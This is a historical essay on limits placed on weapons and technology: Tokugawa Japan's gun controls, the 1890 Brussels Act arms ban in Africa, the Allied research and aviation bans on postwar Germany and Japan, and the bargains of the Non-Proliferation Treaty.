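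Perrin's supporters could reply, largely correctly, that few people fired these guns at anyone. After the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38, in which peasants shot at government troops and held out against a much larger army, Japan had no serious civil war for more than two centuries. Crowds sometimes brought guns to later protests, but fired them as signals. Historians whom Enomoto cites describe an informal pact in which lords and protesting peasants did not shoot at each other. The lords feared losing their legitimacy if they broke it. Fear also restrained the villages, because an edict of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used guns, bows or spears in a quarrel over land or water.

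One lord relied on something like this pact soon after the rebellion. The lord of Karatsu, who had ruled part of the rebel area, confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels there. The shogunate then gave that land to a new lord, Ieharu Yamazaki, who returned the guns in 1639.

### How the shogunate controlled guns

The first controls applied to the people who made guns. In 1607 the shogunate ordered gun and powder makers to work at Nagahama, the district that includes the gunsmiths' village of Kunitomo. The smiths could not travel to other provinces, share their methods or sell a gun without first reporting to Edo. A magistrate of guns supervised them. The shogunate paid them a stipend whether they worked or not, to give idle smiths less reason to sell guns in secret. By about 1625 Kunitomo had four master families and forty ordinary ones.

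The stipend worked less well for ordinary smiths. *鉄砲の伝来と国友を中心とした伝播*, Murase's student thesis on Kunitomo, describes an early allowance of 174 koku of rice (a koku is about 180 litres). The heads of the village took 90 koku, which left very little for the ordinary smiths. When the ordinary smiths asked the shogunate to order guns from them, an official refused. The heads then offered to give up the allowance in return for orders, even though they received the largest share of it, and the shogunate agreed to buy 580 koku worth of guns a year.

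Galindo García calls Nagahama the only authorized centre, but the monopoly cannot have been complete, because Sakai, a port near Osaka, was selling thousands of guns a year in the 1650s. *堺の刃物鍛冶と鉄炮鍛冶* (Yabuta 2023), a study of Sakai's blade and gun smiths, shows that officials there relied on reports from the smiths. From 1696, a smith who took an order for a gun firing a ball of about 38 grams or more had to tell the town magistrate at once. The smiths reported smaller guns once a month, and at the end of the year their elders sent Osaka a ledger of all orders, shop sales and repairs.

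Officials read these reports. In 1743 the shogun's chief official in Osaka heard that one lord had ordered 800 new guns from Sakai. Officials summoned the two smiths and found that the order was for repairs to 250 old guns. After that, smiths had to submit a written statement for any order of fifty or more guns.

Controls on gun owners came later and tightened in steps. In 1657 the shogunate allowed villagers in the Kantō, the region around Edo, to use guns only to hunt in the mountains or protect crops. In 1661 it told the lords there to license hunters and seize any other guns they found. The shogun Tsunayoshi extended such rules nationwide in the 1680s, and in 1687 he created a commissioner of firearms to track down unregistered guns in the Kantō. Part of the reason for these controls was a fear that masterless samurai and bandits would arm themselves. Tsunayoshi also wanted to make a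 warrior government less violent, and his edicts protecting animals told farmers to frighten deer and boar with blank shots.

Villages did much of the daily work of gun control. A farmer's gun nominally belonged to the lord, who lent it out for a season or a year with a wooden plaque as the licence. The village kept track of the licences and paid for repairs, which required permission. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep using a gun for another year, but the village judged him selfish and gave the gun to a neighbour it trusted. An inspector from Edo could not have known whom to refuse, so here the state relied on the kind of local knowledge that an Amish congregation uses to regulate itself, though the congregation also writes the rule.

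### How many guns did the smiths make?

Perrin was right that gun-making declined steeply, but the published figures need some care. Galindo García gives both about 500 guns and fewer than fifty for Sakai around 1700, citing the same page of a book by the gun historian Takehisa Udagawa each time.

Yabuta's figures show that 500 is correct and that 50 is probably a one-digit error. They come from a 1694 handbook listing the orders Sakai received each year from 1652, and by the end of the series the number had just dropped below 500. The figures count all orders, including repairs, so the number of new guns would have been smaller. Between seventy and a hundred smiths shared this work. Yabuta, who does not otherwise follow Perrin, remarks that the title *Giving Up the Gun* suits such a slump.

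| Period | Guns at Sakai | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1620s | about 290 a year | Galindo García |
| 1653 | 3,883 | Galindo García |
| 1657 | 2,483 | Galindo García |
| 1690s | just under 500 a year | Yabuta |
| 1708–1742 | mostly repairs, in batches of 50 to 100 | Yabuta |
| 1861–1863 | more than 1,500 in orders | Yabuta |

The figures for Kunitomo have a similar problem. Galindo García writes that its smiths made 53 large guns and 334 small ones between 1625 and 1673, which would be about eight guns a year from forty-four families. The blogger lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, cites the same two numbers from Perrin's book, but as a standing order for 53 large guns one year and 334 small ones the next.

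Prices support the standing order's average of 190 guns a year over the eight a year that Galindo García's total implies. According to Murase, the shogunate was spending about 500 ryō (a gold coin) a year on Kunitomo guns in 1672. That would be more than sixty ryō each for eight guns, but less than three each for 190. The lower price is far more believable, since nine Sakai smiths repaired 150 guns in 1751 for 108 ryō in all. Even if Kunitomo did make 190 guns a year, that was not many for a country that had fought its wars with them. At that rate, the village would have needed about fifty years to equip 10,000 gunners.

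The decline also did not last. Yabuta calls the first half of the eighteenth century an age of repair, when lords sent in guns that had been ageing in castle towers since the wars. One small domain, Takatori, had 349 guns overhauled in four batches. In 1746 the Sakai smiths won permission to make guns for peasants and hunters. The Inoue family, whose workshop and some 20,000 documents survive, was making about thirty new guns a year in the 1750s and more than 200 by the early 1840s. By 1842 Sakai's nineteen gunsmithing houses had 239 lords and other high-ranking samurai as customers. One of the last Inoue gunsmiths remembered the 1820s and 1830s as the trade's golden age, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Japan had given up the gun.

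### Samurai, lords and hidden guns

Samurai had no reason to give up their guns, because the rules mostly affected other people. They turned shooting into a martial art with its own schools and secret teachings, and eight of these schools produced seventy-two scrolls on marksmanship between 1608 and 1621. From 1620 the shogun's New Year ceremonies included a volley of gunfire. *Displaying Authority*, a thesis on Tokugawa pageantry (Lauro 2012), describes the use of guns in hunts, funerals and weddings. A painted screen of a future shogun's visit to a shrine in 1642 shows ten matchlocks in scarlet leather covers. Lauro rejects Perrin's idea of a "reversion to the sword" and argues that guns helped a warrior class justify its rank when it had no wars to fight.

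The lords also benefited when officials took guns from peasants. Villagers who had owned guns now had to borrow them, and the lord decided who could. But the shogunate was wary of the lords too. It made them live in Edo in alternate years and keep their wives and heirs there as hostages. The expense left them little money for an army. Guards on the roads into the city checked for smuggled guns and for lords' wives trying to leave.

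Many lords obeyed mainly for show. Galindo García describes a tacit arrangement in which lords acknowledged every edict but applied only as much as suited their domains, and could expect the shogunate to overlook this as long as there was no public disorder. The shogunate had to repeat its 1661 licensing order in 1675, which would not have been necessary if the lords had carried it out. According to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, from Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT), the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn gunmaking and then set up a hidden gun works at home.

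Peasants hid guns as well. Applying for a licence was slow and did not always succeed, and local smiths would sell guns without one. In the late 1830s inspectors found hidden guns in 498 villages of the Kantō. The shogunate chose to register most of these guns and promised not to punish owners who came forward. The counting was rough. Howell's records from the village of Sanbagawa show that villagers counted 94 guns a week before the official inspection, and a recount by local officials found six more.

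Most of the hidden guns that inspectors found were kept, like licensed ones, to protect crops. This is probably why the evasion did the regime so little harm. The shogunate wanted to prevent an armed rising, and a farmer who used an unregistered gun against boar was no great threat to it.

### Why the matchlock hardly changed

Perrin's case is strongest on gun design. European armies moved from the matchlock to the flintlock, which lights the powder with a spark. The Japanese knew about flintlocks from 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun Yoshimune in 1721. But flintlocks remained gifts and curiosities, and Japanese smiths were still making matchlocks in the 1850s.

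Historians quoted by the blogger lupusyonderboy disagree about why guns declined. Conrad Totman, reviewing Perrin, wrote that "guns went out of style because war ended", and Peter Lorge thinks that peace made gunpowder irrelevant. But Alexander Astroth argues in a 2013 paper that the shogunate deliberately ended gun manufacturing and innovation, and that its controls kept lords from getting guns at home or abroad.

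The timing of orders partly supports both explanations. The Tokugawa destroyed their last great rival at Osaka in 1615, but Sakai's orders in 1653 were more than ten times their level in the 1620s, which would be surprising if peace alone had killed the trade. The steepest falls came in the early 1670s and around 1700, after the shogunate had tightened its licensing rules and then extended them to the whole country, which favours Astroth's explanation. But Astroth goes too far in describing lords who could not obtain guns, since hundreds of them were ordering from Sakai in the 1840s. By then Russian ships were appearing in the north and the shogunate was encouraging military training. The trade picked up in response to this threat, as Totman and Lorge would expect, and smiths who had mostly made small guns began making heavy ones, including some that fired a ball of about 375 grams.

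Peace and regulation probably reinforced each other. European states kept buying better guns because their neighbours did, while a Japanese lord with a better gun had no enemy to fight and would have alarmed the shogunate. Lords spent their money on gold inlay and handsome cases instead. Farmers needed a gun loud enough to scare boar, and often inherited an old one along with its licence. Smiths depended on official approval for their sales, so an inventor had few customers and was likely to get into trouble with officials. Smiths did make modest improvements, and Kunitomo's barrels grew narrower and lighter over the years.

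The shogunate stopped at least one invention outright. Murase describes how Kunitomo Ikkansai, a gunsmith who later built telescopes, repaired a Dutch air gun that other craftsmen had been unable to mend, and in 1819 made an improved version. The lord who had ordered it wanted it kept quiet because he feared the government might ban it. The shogunate did ban it in 1820, and by then or soon after Ikkansai had made fourteen.

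### Ships

The limits on ships were closer to a real technology ceiling than the limits on guns. Japanese shipbuilders could make ocean-going vessels, and in 1613 the lord of Sendai sent one across the Pacific to Mexico. Galindo García dates the first limits on building such ships to 1605. The shogunate's 1635 code for the lords banned ships that could carry more than 500 koku, about 75 tonnes of rice, though the shogunate soon exempted merchant ships. The shogunate was also closing the country to most foreigners. It expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and then confined the Dutch to a small island in Nagasaki harbour.

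The two policies supported each other. A lord who could not send a ship abroad could not easily buy guns there. The western lords, who had grown rich on trade with the mainland, were among those the Tokugawa trusted least. A large ship is also much harder to hide than a matchlock. The shogunate lifted the ban on large ships in 1853, a few months after Commodore Perry's American warships arrived.

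### A ceiling that the rulers chose

The shogunate, rather than Japan as a whole, chose the limit on guns for its own purposes and could loosen it whenever it liked, as Yoshimune did in 1722 by encouraging farmers to use live ammunition again. It imposed the limit on lords, smiths and peasants, who could not lift it but had some influence over how it worked. Lords decided how strictly to apply it, villages ran the licences, and smiths could petition for changes. Kunitomo's smiths won the right to take private orders in 1731, fifteen years before Sakai's.

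The limit also covered less than Perrin thought. It governed who could make guns, who could keep them and for what purpose, and the shogunate kept plenty of its own. This makes it a poor precedent for abolishing a weapon, but better evidence that one strong government with no foreign enemy nearby can restrict a dangerous technology to a few permitted uses for two centuries. The blogger lupusyonderboy, who accepts many of the criticisms of Perrin, would still be glad to see nuclear weapons go out of style in the same way. But nuclear states have rivals, and no government above them can impose such a limit.

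The policy eventually hurt the shogunate itself. When officials began to worry about foreign fleets in the 1840s, the shogunate had too little money to rearm and a gun industry far behind Europe's. It had to let the lords arm themselves, and in the 1860s the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū led the armies that overthrew it.

Enomoto also thinks many writers are wrong to trace Japan's strict modern gun laws to the Tokugawa. The general ban on civilian firearms grew out of the Allied occupation after 1945. The Allied command ordered the Japanese government to collect weapons from civilians and refused officials' request to exempt swords. By the end of March 1946 the authorities had collected about 396,000 rifles, 384,000 hunting guns and nearly 900,000 swords. An ordinance that June prohibited civilians from owning guns without a licence, and its successors are still in force.

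## What happened when foreign powers capped a people's technology?

The Tokugawa shogunate wrote its own gun rules and could relax them when they no longer suited it. Africans in the 1890s, and Germans and Japanese after 1945, lived under limits that foreign governments set and only foreign governments could lift.

### The Brussels Act of 1890

Seventeen governments signed the General Act of the Brussels Conference, a treaty against the African slave trade, on 2 July 1890. Its first article, in the English text of U.S. Statutes at Large's *General Act—Slave Trade*, lists limits on modern firearms alongside forts, railways, steamboats and telegraph lines as ways to suppress the trade. Article VIII prohibited the import of firearms, "and especially of rifles and improved weapons", into a belt of Africa between 20 degrees north and 22 degrees south, roughly from the southern Sahara to the Limpopo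 River. The stated reason was that guns drove slave raiding and wars between African peoples, who could not survive unless the powers restricted the firearms trade.

To enforce the ban, Article IX required importers to deposit all guns in a public warehouse at their own expense. Officials would not release rifles, magazine guns, breech-loaders (which load from the rear and so fire much faster) or their cartridges. Merchants could take out only smoothbore flintlocks and common "trade powder" for sale, and every six months they had to report where these had gone. Local officials decided which districts could buy them. Districts where the slave trade was active could buy none, so the people whom slavers were raiding had the least lawful access to guns.

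According to *Notes on the Arms Trade and Government Policy in Southern Africa* (1971), Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, once worried that restricting arms would leave Africans unprotected against slave raiders and concession hunters. He later decided to limit modern rifles anyway, to prevent Arabs in East Africa from arming against Europeans.

The exemptions mostly served the colonizers. Governments could arm their own forces and police. Travellers could carry a gun if their government certified that it was for self-defence, and officials could license other individuals who gave "sufficient guarantees" that they would not pass the weapon on. Officials stamped and registered each such gun, and permits lasted five years. Article X generally required a power on the coast to let weapons through to another signatory's inland territory if they were for that government, for troops protecting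 missions and trading stations, or for named people.

The signatories were most European states, the United States, the Ottoman Empire, Persia, Zanzibar and the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as his own possession. Zanzibar was the only signatory with a local ruler inside the belt. The two men who signed for its sultan, John Kirk and Wilhelm Göhring, were also delegates for Britain and Germany.

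*Banning the sale of modern firearms in Africa* (Brahm, 2021) traces the scheme to a naval blockade of the East African coast in 1888–89, after which German officials drafted controls that the conference largely adopted. Germany mainly wanted to keep weapons from rebels in its East African protectorate, although humanitarian campaigners sincerely believed that the gun trade armed slave raiders. The controls also came as European armies were re-equipping with magazine rifles, which sent good second-hand weapons to Africa cheaply and in growing numbers.

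The line between rifles and flintlocks also suited the gunmakers of Liège, in Belgium, which hosted the conference. In early 1890 they told the Belgian government that they held 300,000 to 400,000 guns, worth five or six francs each, that only African buyers would want. Their workshops had been converting old army guns back into flintlocks for years, because buyers around the Congo estuary preferred a lock that needed only a piece of flint. A local smith could repair such a gun, and it could fire iron slugs or even stones. In that region the limit was close to what people were already buying. Around 1900, Belgium was still selling about £80,000 worth of guns a year to Africa.

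### How far the powers enforced it

The treaty took effect on 31 August 1891, according to UK Parliament's *General Act of the Brussels Conference relative to the African Slave Trade*, and in April 1892 for the United States. Enforcement depended on who controlled the coast. In 1894 an MP asked whether Britain could apply the articles in parts of East Africa that it had not yet made a protectorate. The reply in Hansard was that the parties could stop the traffic wherever they could exercise authority, but they could not do so in much of the belt.

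Foreign caps on a people's technology sometimes failed. In January 1895 fighters from Brass, in Britain's Niger Coast Protectorate, attacked the Royal Niger Company's station at Akassa. That March a member of Parliament asked whether 1,500 rifles had recently reached Brass. According to Hansard, Edward Grey replied for the government that such an import was contrary to the Act, and that an inquiry would look into how the people there got so many modern guns.

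Smugglers did well on land frontiers. In North-Western Rhodesia, now part of Zambia, the British administration banned unlicensed gun imports in 1901, but traders from Portuguese Angola kept bringing them in, and British officials suspected Portuguese officials of sharing the profits. The border was disputed until 1905, so traders could escape British patrols by retreating into the disputed area. In 1903 the Lozi king, Lewanika, persuaded the administration to order 4,000 cartridges for his trusted headmen. The administration hoped a legal supply would end the illegal trade, but it did not. By 1911 patrols were more effective. They caught a trader named Ferreira with 65 guns and expelled him, and when he returned a few months later they seized his stock and burned his camp.

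Even so, Cooper (2018), in *Race, Sovereignty and Free Trade*, argues that governments implemented the Act more widely than historians have recognised. The Act was part of a larger effort to decide which people could own which grades of weapon. North-Eastern Rhodesia almost completely disarmed its African population, while its western neighbour at first left ownership unregulated because officials treated the land as Lewanika's by treaty.

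### The effect on African armies

African states that could still buy rifles often fought well. Harvey, in a thesis on West African armies, argues that European firearms helped them in both conventional and guerrilla warfare, and that Ashanti forces slowed the British advance in what became the Gold Coast. Samori Touré, who ruled a large state in the West African interior, replaced his army's muskets with breech-loaders and repeaters between mid-1891 and mid-1892, just as the Act took effect. He bought them from traders in Freetown, a British port inside the belt, and also had craftsmen making firearms. The French advance then cut him off from at least some of his suppliers, and he spent the next several years looking for new ones. The French captured him in 1898.

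Ethiopia is the clearest exception. Italy believed that an 1889 treaty had made the country its protectorate, and it had supplied Emperor Menelik with thousands of rifles in the years before they fell out. Menelik defeated the Italian army at Adwa on 1 March 1896, according to 1914-1918-online. The treaty text from the UK Foreign Office shows that Britain then agreed to let his weapons cross British territory, subject to the Brussels rules.

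In an agreement of 13 December 1906 (UK Foreign Office, 1907), Britain, France and Italy promised to supervise the arms entering Ethiopia through their ports. According to *Ambassador McCormick to the Secretary of State*, they would grant permits only when the Ethiopian government named the recipients and certified that the guns were not for sale. They also agreed to press the emperor to ban the trade himself. He had some say over the limit because he had defeated Italy, one of the powers enforcing it.

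Samori's case suggests that occupying the coast and the trade routes did more to disarm African armies than the treaty did. Colonial forces also had artillery and machine guns, which no African state could buy in comparable numbers. At Omdurman in 1898, Anglo-Egyptian troops killed more than 10,000 Sudanese, many of whom had rifles, and lost about fifty men. The treaty probably did less to win these wars than to keep people disarmed afterwards, when a district officer could register each gun and cut off the supply of cartridges.

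Article XIV kept the firearms rules in force for twelve years, after which they renewed automatically every two years unless a signatory gave notice or asked for a revision. *Zoning Control* (2022), which follows the Act to the end of the First World War, describes it as a legal justification for colonial rule. In 1919 several of the victors signed a replacement at Saint-Germain, partly because they feared that surplus rifles from the war would reach their colonies. The new limits covered a larger area, including nearly all of Africa and much of the Middle East, even though the slave trade that had justified the original ones had greatly declined.

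### Germany under Law No. 25

The four powers occupying Germany limited what its scientists could study as well as what its factories could make. On 29 April 1946, the Control Council, the joint Allied authority in Berlin, issued Law No. 25 to stop military research, control any other research that could create a "war potential", and steer the rest toward peaceful uses (Control Council, 1946).

The law sorted research by subject and by how close it was to application. It banned applied work on anything mainly military and on listed subjects including nuclear physics, aerodynamics and aircraft engines. *Applied Science Restricted In Germany* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1946) also lists rocket propulsion, gas turbines and the remote control of aircraft among the banned subjects, and notes that the law covered universities, technical colleges and the Kaiser Wilhelm institutes, Germany's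 leading research laboratories. Applied work on a second list of subjects needed written permission from the commander of the occupation zone.

Under the Control Council's law, scientists could still do fundamental research in nuclear physics or aerodynamics, and applied research on subjects outside both lists, but they had to notify the commander first. The notice had to describe the project and its "potentialities", so a physicist had to predict what basic research might lead to. Institutes also had to send an annual report on all their work, in language as non-technical as possible, and, on demand, an inventory of their equipment and a statement of their accounts. The Council set penalties of up to five years in prison, fifteen years' hard labour or, in serious cases, death.

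These reports gave the occupiers useful intelligence. The CIA notice *Research Establishments* offers, on loan from the agency's library, a complete set of the forms that institutes in the American zone filed between 1946 and 1948, in German and English. Inspectors who require full disclosure usually learn something from it, and they can use what they learn if they are also competitors.

The Allies kept working on the technologies they had forbidden in Germany. The United States brought over about 1,600 German scientists and engineers, including the rocket designer Wernher von Braun. In the Soviet zone, German engineers kept reconstructing V-2 rockets until October 1946, when Soviet troops put more than 2,000 specialists and their families on trains to the Soviet Union. France hired the BMW team that later designed the French Atar jet engine.

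When West Germany gained its own government in 1949, the three western powers kept control of disarmament, including related scientific research, restrictions on industry, and civil aviation. The charter in the Federal Register (1949) listed this first among the exceptions to the new state's full legislative power. That control ended on 5 May 1955, when the agreements that made West Germany sovereign and let it join NATO took effect.

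### Japan's cyclotrons and aircraft

In Japan the occupiers were almost entirely American, and they began by destroying equipment. On 24 November 1945 American soldiers started breaking up the country's cyclotrons, which accelerate particles for research, at the Riken institute in Tokyo and at the universities of Osaka and Kyoto. They dumped the Tokyo machines in the sea. Only weeks earlier, occupation officials had given Yoshio Nishina, the physicist who had built the Tokyo machines, permission to use the larger one for biology and medicine.

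American scientists protested, and Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, admitted that the destruction had been a mistake. The order had gone out in his name without his seeing it, and the officers who drafted it had not asked a physicist whether the machines were dangerous. A cyclotron of that time could not produce a useful amount of bomb material, and Nishina's could have made isotopes for hospitals.

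Other limits on nuclear work were less crude. A September 1945 directive banned research aimed at separating uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. A December 1946 proposal in U.S. State Department records would have let Japan mine and refine radioactive materials only with specific approval from the occupation's supreme commander and under surveillance to prevent stockpiling. Officials also drafted a policy to control fundamental research and university teaching in nuclear physics.

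The aviation ban went further. An order of November 1945 prohibited Japanese people from owning, building or flying aircraft, and from teaching or studying aeronautics, so universities closed their aeronautics departments. Japan Air Lines began flying in October 1951, but with American aircraft and crews. The ban ended in the spring of 1952, when the peace treaty came into force.

### What the limits changed

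Many German experts left because foreign governments recruited or seized them, and most of von Braun's group was in America before Law No. 25 was enacted. The ban played a larger part in aircraft designers' decisions to leave. Kurt Tank, who had designed the Focke-Wulf 190 fighter, moved to Argentina and later to India, where he designed a jet fighter. Willy Messerschmitt designed aircraft in Spain while his company made sewing machines and tiny three-wheeled cars.

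Most Japanese engineers stayed in Japan and changed fields. Tadanao Miki, who had designed naval bombers, worked on streamlined trains at the national railways' research institute. Tadashi Matsudaira, who had studied flutter in fighter wings, worked out why carriages shook at high speed. Their research contributed to the bullet train, which opened in 1964. Tatsuo Hasegawa, another aircraft designer, led the development of the Toyota Corolla. Nakajima Aircraft's successor companies built scooters, at first with leftover bomber wheels, and later built Subaru cars.

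The ban only partly explains these successes, because Japan's military was ruined and the country would have had far fewer jobs for aircraft designers anyway. The ban made their move to other work nearly complete and kept it that way for more than six years.

Those years set aviation back because they fell in the first decade of the jet age. Germany had put a jet fighter into service in 1944. After 1955 its firms relearned how to build aircraft largely by making American fighters under licence, and they returned to large airliners only through Airbus, a partnership with France. Japan's first post-war airliner, the YS-11, flew in 1962 with British engines but did not sell well enough to make money. Lifting a ban earlier would not have guaranteed success. East Germany built a jet airliner in the 1950s with engineers who had come back from the Soviet Union, flew it in 1958 and cancelled it in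 1961 because the Soviet Union would not buy it.

The nuclear delay is harder to attribute to the ceiling. Japan and West Germany each started their first research reactor in 1957, nine years after France and three after neutral Sweden. But Italy, which had also lost the war and whose peace treaty forbade atomic weapons but not reactor research, started its first in 1959. Until the mid-1950s the United States withheld enriched uranium and much of its reactor knowledge from nearly every country, and American suppliers provided both the German and the Japanese reactor once that policy changed. The occupation controls probably deprived both countries of a few years of experience with materials and engineering, but ending them sooner might not have produced a reactor much sooner.

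Theoretical physics suffered least. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga did much of his Nobel-winning work on quantum electrodynamics in occupied Tokyo, with little food and hardly any laboratory facilities. Experimental physicists lost more. Riken did not have a working cyclotron again until 1952.

Meanwhile the permitted industries grew very fast. West German output roughly doubled in real terms during the 1950s, and by 1956 Japan was building more ships than any other country. The ceiling probably helped by pushing talent and money out of weapons and into consumer goods, as the railway and car engineers suggest, but there were several other causes. Much of Germany's machinery had survived the bombing, millions of refugees from the east provided skilled labour, and the currency reform of 1948 put goods back in the shops. American aid, including about $1.4 billion to West Germany under the Marshall Plan,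 paid for food and raw materials. The Korean War then brought many orders, including orders for army trucks from Toyota when the company was close to failure.

Saving money on defence explains less of West Germany's and Japan's post-war growth than people often suppose. West Germany had no army in the early 1950s, but it paid heavily towards the cost of the foreign troops stationed there. Italy also grew quickly in the 1950s without a comparable ban on research, which suggests that post-war recovery and expanding trade would have produced strong growth in Germany and Japan under almost any limits on aircraft and physics research.

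### Germany's renunciation

West Germany accepted a different ceiling as the occupation ended. In August 1954 the French parliament rejected a plan for a joint European army that would have included German troops. When western governments met in London a few weeks later to find another way to rearm West Germany, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer declared that the country would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The promise became part of the treaties that restored sovereignty in 1955, and the Western European Union, a defence pact of seven countries, ran an agency to verify compliance. The same treaties barred West Germany from making long-range missiles, strategic bombers and large warships unless its allies agreed to relax the limits.

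Adenauer offered the limit himself and presented it as voluntary, but West Germany was still under occupation, and France was unlikely to agree to a German army without some such promise. The limit was part of a bargain that gave West Germany sovereignty, an army and NATO's protection.

The promise ruled out making the weapons in Germany but did not mention buying them or helping to make them elsewhere. Adenauer recalled John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, telling him in London that it would hold only as long as circumstances stayed the same. In 1957 and 1958 West German, French and Italian ministers discussed producing nuclear weapons together, until Charles de Gaulle returned to power in France and ended the talks. American nuclear weapons were by then stationed in Germany, and German units trained to use some of them, although the warheads stayed in American custody.

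Support for the limit also grew inside Germany. In April 1957, Adenauer described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a development of artillery. Eighteen leading physicists, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, then publicly refused to help make, test or use them. Large protests followed in 1958. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975, making the same promise to most of the world that it had already made to its neighbours.

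In 1990 the two German states and the four wartime Allies signed the treaty that allowed reunification. The Germans reaffirmed that they would not make, possess or control nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, a broader promise than Adenauer's, and agreed to keep their armed forces to 370,000. In return the Allies gave up their remaining rights over Germany. By then Germans had lived with the weapons limit for 36 years and no government had tried to cancel it, which is good evidence that many of them would have chosen it. But the treaty has no withdrawal clause, so they still can't lift the limit by their own procedure, as they could with a ceiling they had chosen.

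### Did good conduct bring revision?

If good conduct loosened these limits, they should have eased after the capped people proved trustworthy. If the guarantors' interests mattered more, the limits should have changed when those interests did, regardless of how the people had behaved.

German steel is a good test of why foreign powers relax limits, because the Allies changed the cap several times. In March 1946 they capped production at 5.8 million tons a year for the whole country. In August 1947 Britain and the United States raised the figure to 10.7 million for their two zones alone. They did so because Europe needed steel and they were tired of paying to feed the Germans. West Germany had no government yet whose behaviour could have earned the increase. The western powers loosened the limit again after the Korean War began in 1950, when they wanted German steel for their own defence.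 In the same year, Japanese firms were repairing American military aircraft, although Japan was still forbidden to build its own.

The limits imposed on Germany after the First World War are the opposite case. The German army secretly broke the Treaty of Versailles during the 1920s by training pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. In March 1935 Hitler openly repudiated the treaty's military limits, Germany's worst breach up to then. Three months later Britain, which wanted to avoid a naval race, signed an agreement that loosened the naval limits and allowed Germany a fleet, including submarines, of up to 35 percent of British tonnage.

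Germany's conduct also mattered. It is hard to imagine the western powers rearming Germany in 1955 under a government that defended Nazism, and the allies gradually relaxed the limits on German warships and missiles over the next thirty years as Germany kept its promises. Adenauer's decision to side firmly with the West was also a kind of good conduct, but it served the guarantors' interests so directly that the two are difficult to separate. Trustworthy behaviour seems to have made revision possible, though its timing depended largely on the Cold War.

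Most Africans under the Brussels Act had no comparable route. No clause let a people regain access to rifles by giving up slave raiding, and in 1890 no African government south of the Sahara except Zanzibar's had a representative who could have asked for such a clause. Menelik and Lewanika won concessions because Britain wanted Menelik's friendship in the Nile valley and the Rhodesian administration thought Lewanika could help it stop the smugglers.

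## What do states gain and lose by accepting a nuclear ceiling?

Most governments today live under a nuclear ceiling that, unlike the Brussels Act, gives them a say in the terms and a way out, at least on paper. This bargained ceiling, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), took effect in 1970 and has about 190 members. Its guarantors are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, the five members that may keep nuclear weapons because they had exploded one before 1967.

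### What each side promised

Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them, accept them from anyone or seek help in making them. Article III requires them to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race "at an early date" and towards nuclear disarmament.

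A state that builds a bomb has plainly broken Article II, but it is much harder to tell when a nuclear state has broken Article VI, which has no deadline. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but most of that drop came from deals between Washington and Moscow as the Cold War ended. The last treaty limiting their long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

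Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not mention enrichment, the process that makes uranium usable in most power reactors and, if continued, in a bomb. Iranian officials have long claimed a right to enrich, and American officials have generally denied it. The treaty does not name a court to settle the dispute. If the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its inspection agreement, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear states have permanent seats and vetoes.

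The main benefit to a non-nuclear state is probably its neighbours' restraint. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* gives this reason in its preamble, which states that the spread of nuclear weapons would "seriously enhance the danger of nuclear war". Argentina and Brazil had both worked on enrichment in secret. In 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's plants, and they joined the treaty later that decade, so neither had to pay for a bomb to match the other's.

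When governments proposed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, people were predicting 25 to 30 nuclear states within twenty years, according to doc.surf's *treaty on the non proliferation of nuclear weapons*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. Today there are nine. The treaty isn't the only reason, because Washington also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to drop weapons programmes.

Access to civilian technology turned out to be a smaller advantage of joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty than its drafters intended. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear equipment exempted India from their restrictions, although it has nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. India thus got much of what Article IV offers without accepting the ceiling.

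### Leaving, amending and extending the treaty

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other members and the Security Council, but it makes the judgement itself. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. In 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and the other members have never formally agreed on whether it left.

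Changing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is much harder than leaving it. Under Article VIII, any member can propose an amendment, and a third of the members can force a conference to consider it. Approval takes a majority of all members, including all five nuclear states and every member then sitting on the IAEA's 35-nation board. Even then, the change binds only the states that ratify it. No amendment has ever passed. A non-nuclear state that dislikes the treaty's terms can realistically only accept them or leave.

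The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with something close to a sunset clause. It had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of its parties would extend it either indefinitely or for fixed periods. At the 1995 conference, Indonesia and several other states wanted renewable 25-year terms, which would have made the nuclear states account regularly for their disarmament obligations under Article VI. The United States and its allies wanted a permanent extension, which the conference adopted without a vote.

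In return, the nuclear states made further promises, including a treaty banning nuclear tests and a stronger review process. The conference also passed a resolution on the Middle East. America's Best History describes the resolution's aim as a zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Governments finished negotiating the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never taken effect, and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist.

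The non-nuclear states gave up a real power in exchange for promises they could not enforce. But they did benefit from the treaty having no expiry date. If it had been due to lapse in 2020, nervous governments would have started preparing for that years earlier, and their neighbours would have noticed.

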